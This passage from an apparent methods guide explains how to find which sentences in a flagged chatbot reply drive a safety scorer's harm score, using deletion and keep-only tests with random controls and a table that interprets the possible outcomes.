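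In the keep-only test, sentence 12 scores 0.86, sentence 31 scores 0.81, and no other sentence scores above 0.22. The second scorer gives the full reply 0.88.

Deleting one sentence at a time misses both harmful sentences, and some harmless sentences have slightly larger effects. The keep-only test finds both, and removing them together lowers the score by 0.79 or 0.76, depending on the operation. None of the 99 random pairs lowers it by nearly as much, so the p-value is 1/100 for each operation. That calculation is valid because the reviewer chose the pair without seeing the deletion effects.

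The reviewer can conclude that the two sentences repeat the same dangerous instruction and that removing both accounts for most of the drop in score on two scorers. The reviewer knows the instruction is dangerous from reading it, not from the scores. The tester would need a regeneration test to learn what led the chatbot to write it.

### What each pattern of results means

Other results would support different conclusions:

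| Result | What the reviewer may conclude | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence has a large effect with both operations, beats the controls and reads as harmful | The sentence moved the scorer and contains harm | Remove it and read the rest |
| One sentence has a large effect but reads as harmless | The scorer may be reacting to its wording, or the reviewer may have missed something | Reread the sentence, reword it and look for harm elsewhere |
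| Several sentences have small separate effects, a large joint effect and high scores alone | The scorer reacts to repeated content | Check every copy |
| Two sentences have large separate effects but low scores alone | The score may depend on their combination | Read them together and measure the interaction |
| Only one operation produces a large effect, or random deletions do as well | The gap may have changed the score | Try another operation, and don't report a location yet |
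| The second scorer still flags the redacted reply | The redacted reply may still be harmful | Have a person decide |
| No sentence or group stands out in any test | No location found | Examine the reply as a whole |

"No location found" can mean that the harm runs through the whole reply, that an important warning is missing, that the guard reacted to the user's prompt, or that the flag was a false alarm. The tester can delete larger blocks, insert warnings that may be missing, or pair the same prompt with a safe reply to see whether the guard still flags it.

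In this case, the tester should not just report the highest-ranked sentence, because highlighting it could make a reviewer too confident that it contains the problem.

The result also does not show that the reply is safe. Subramanian and colleagues' annotators found harm in many of the conversations where no tested span counted as evidence.
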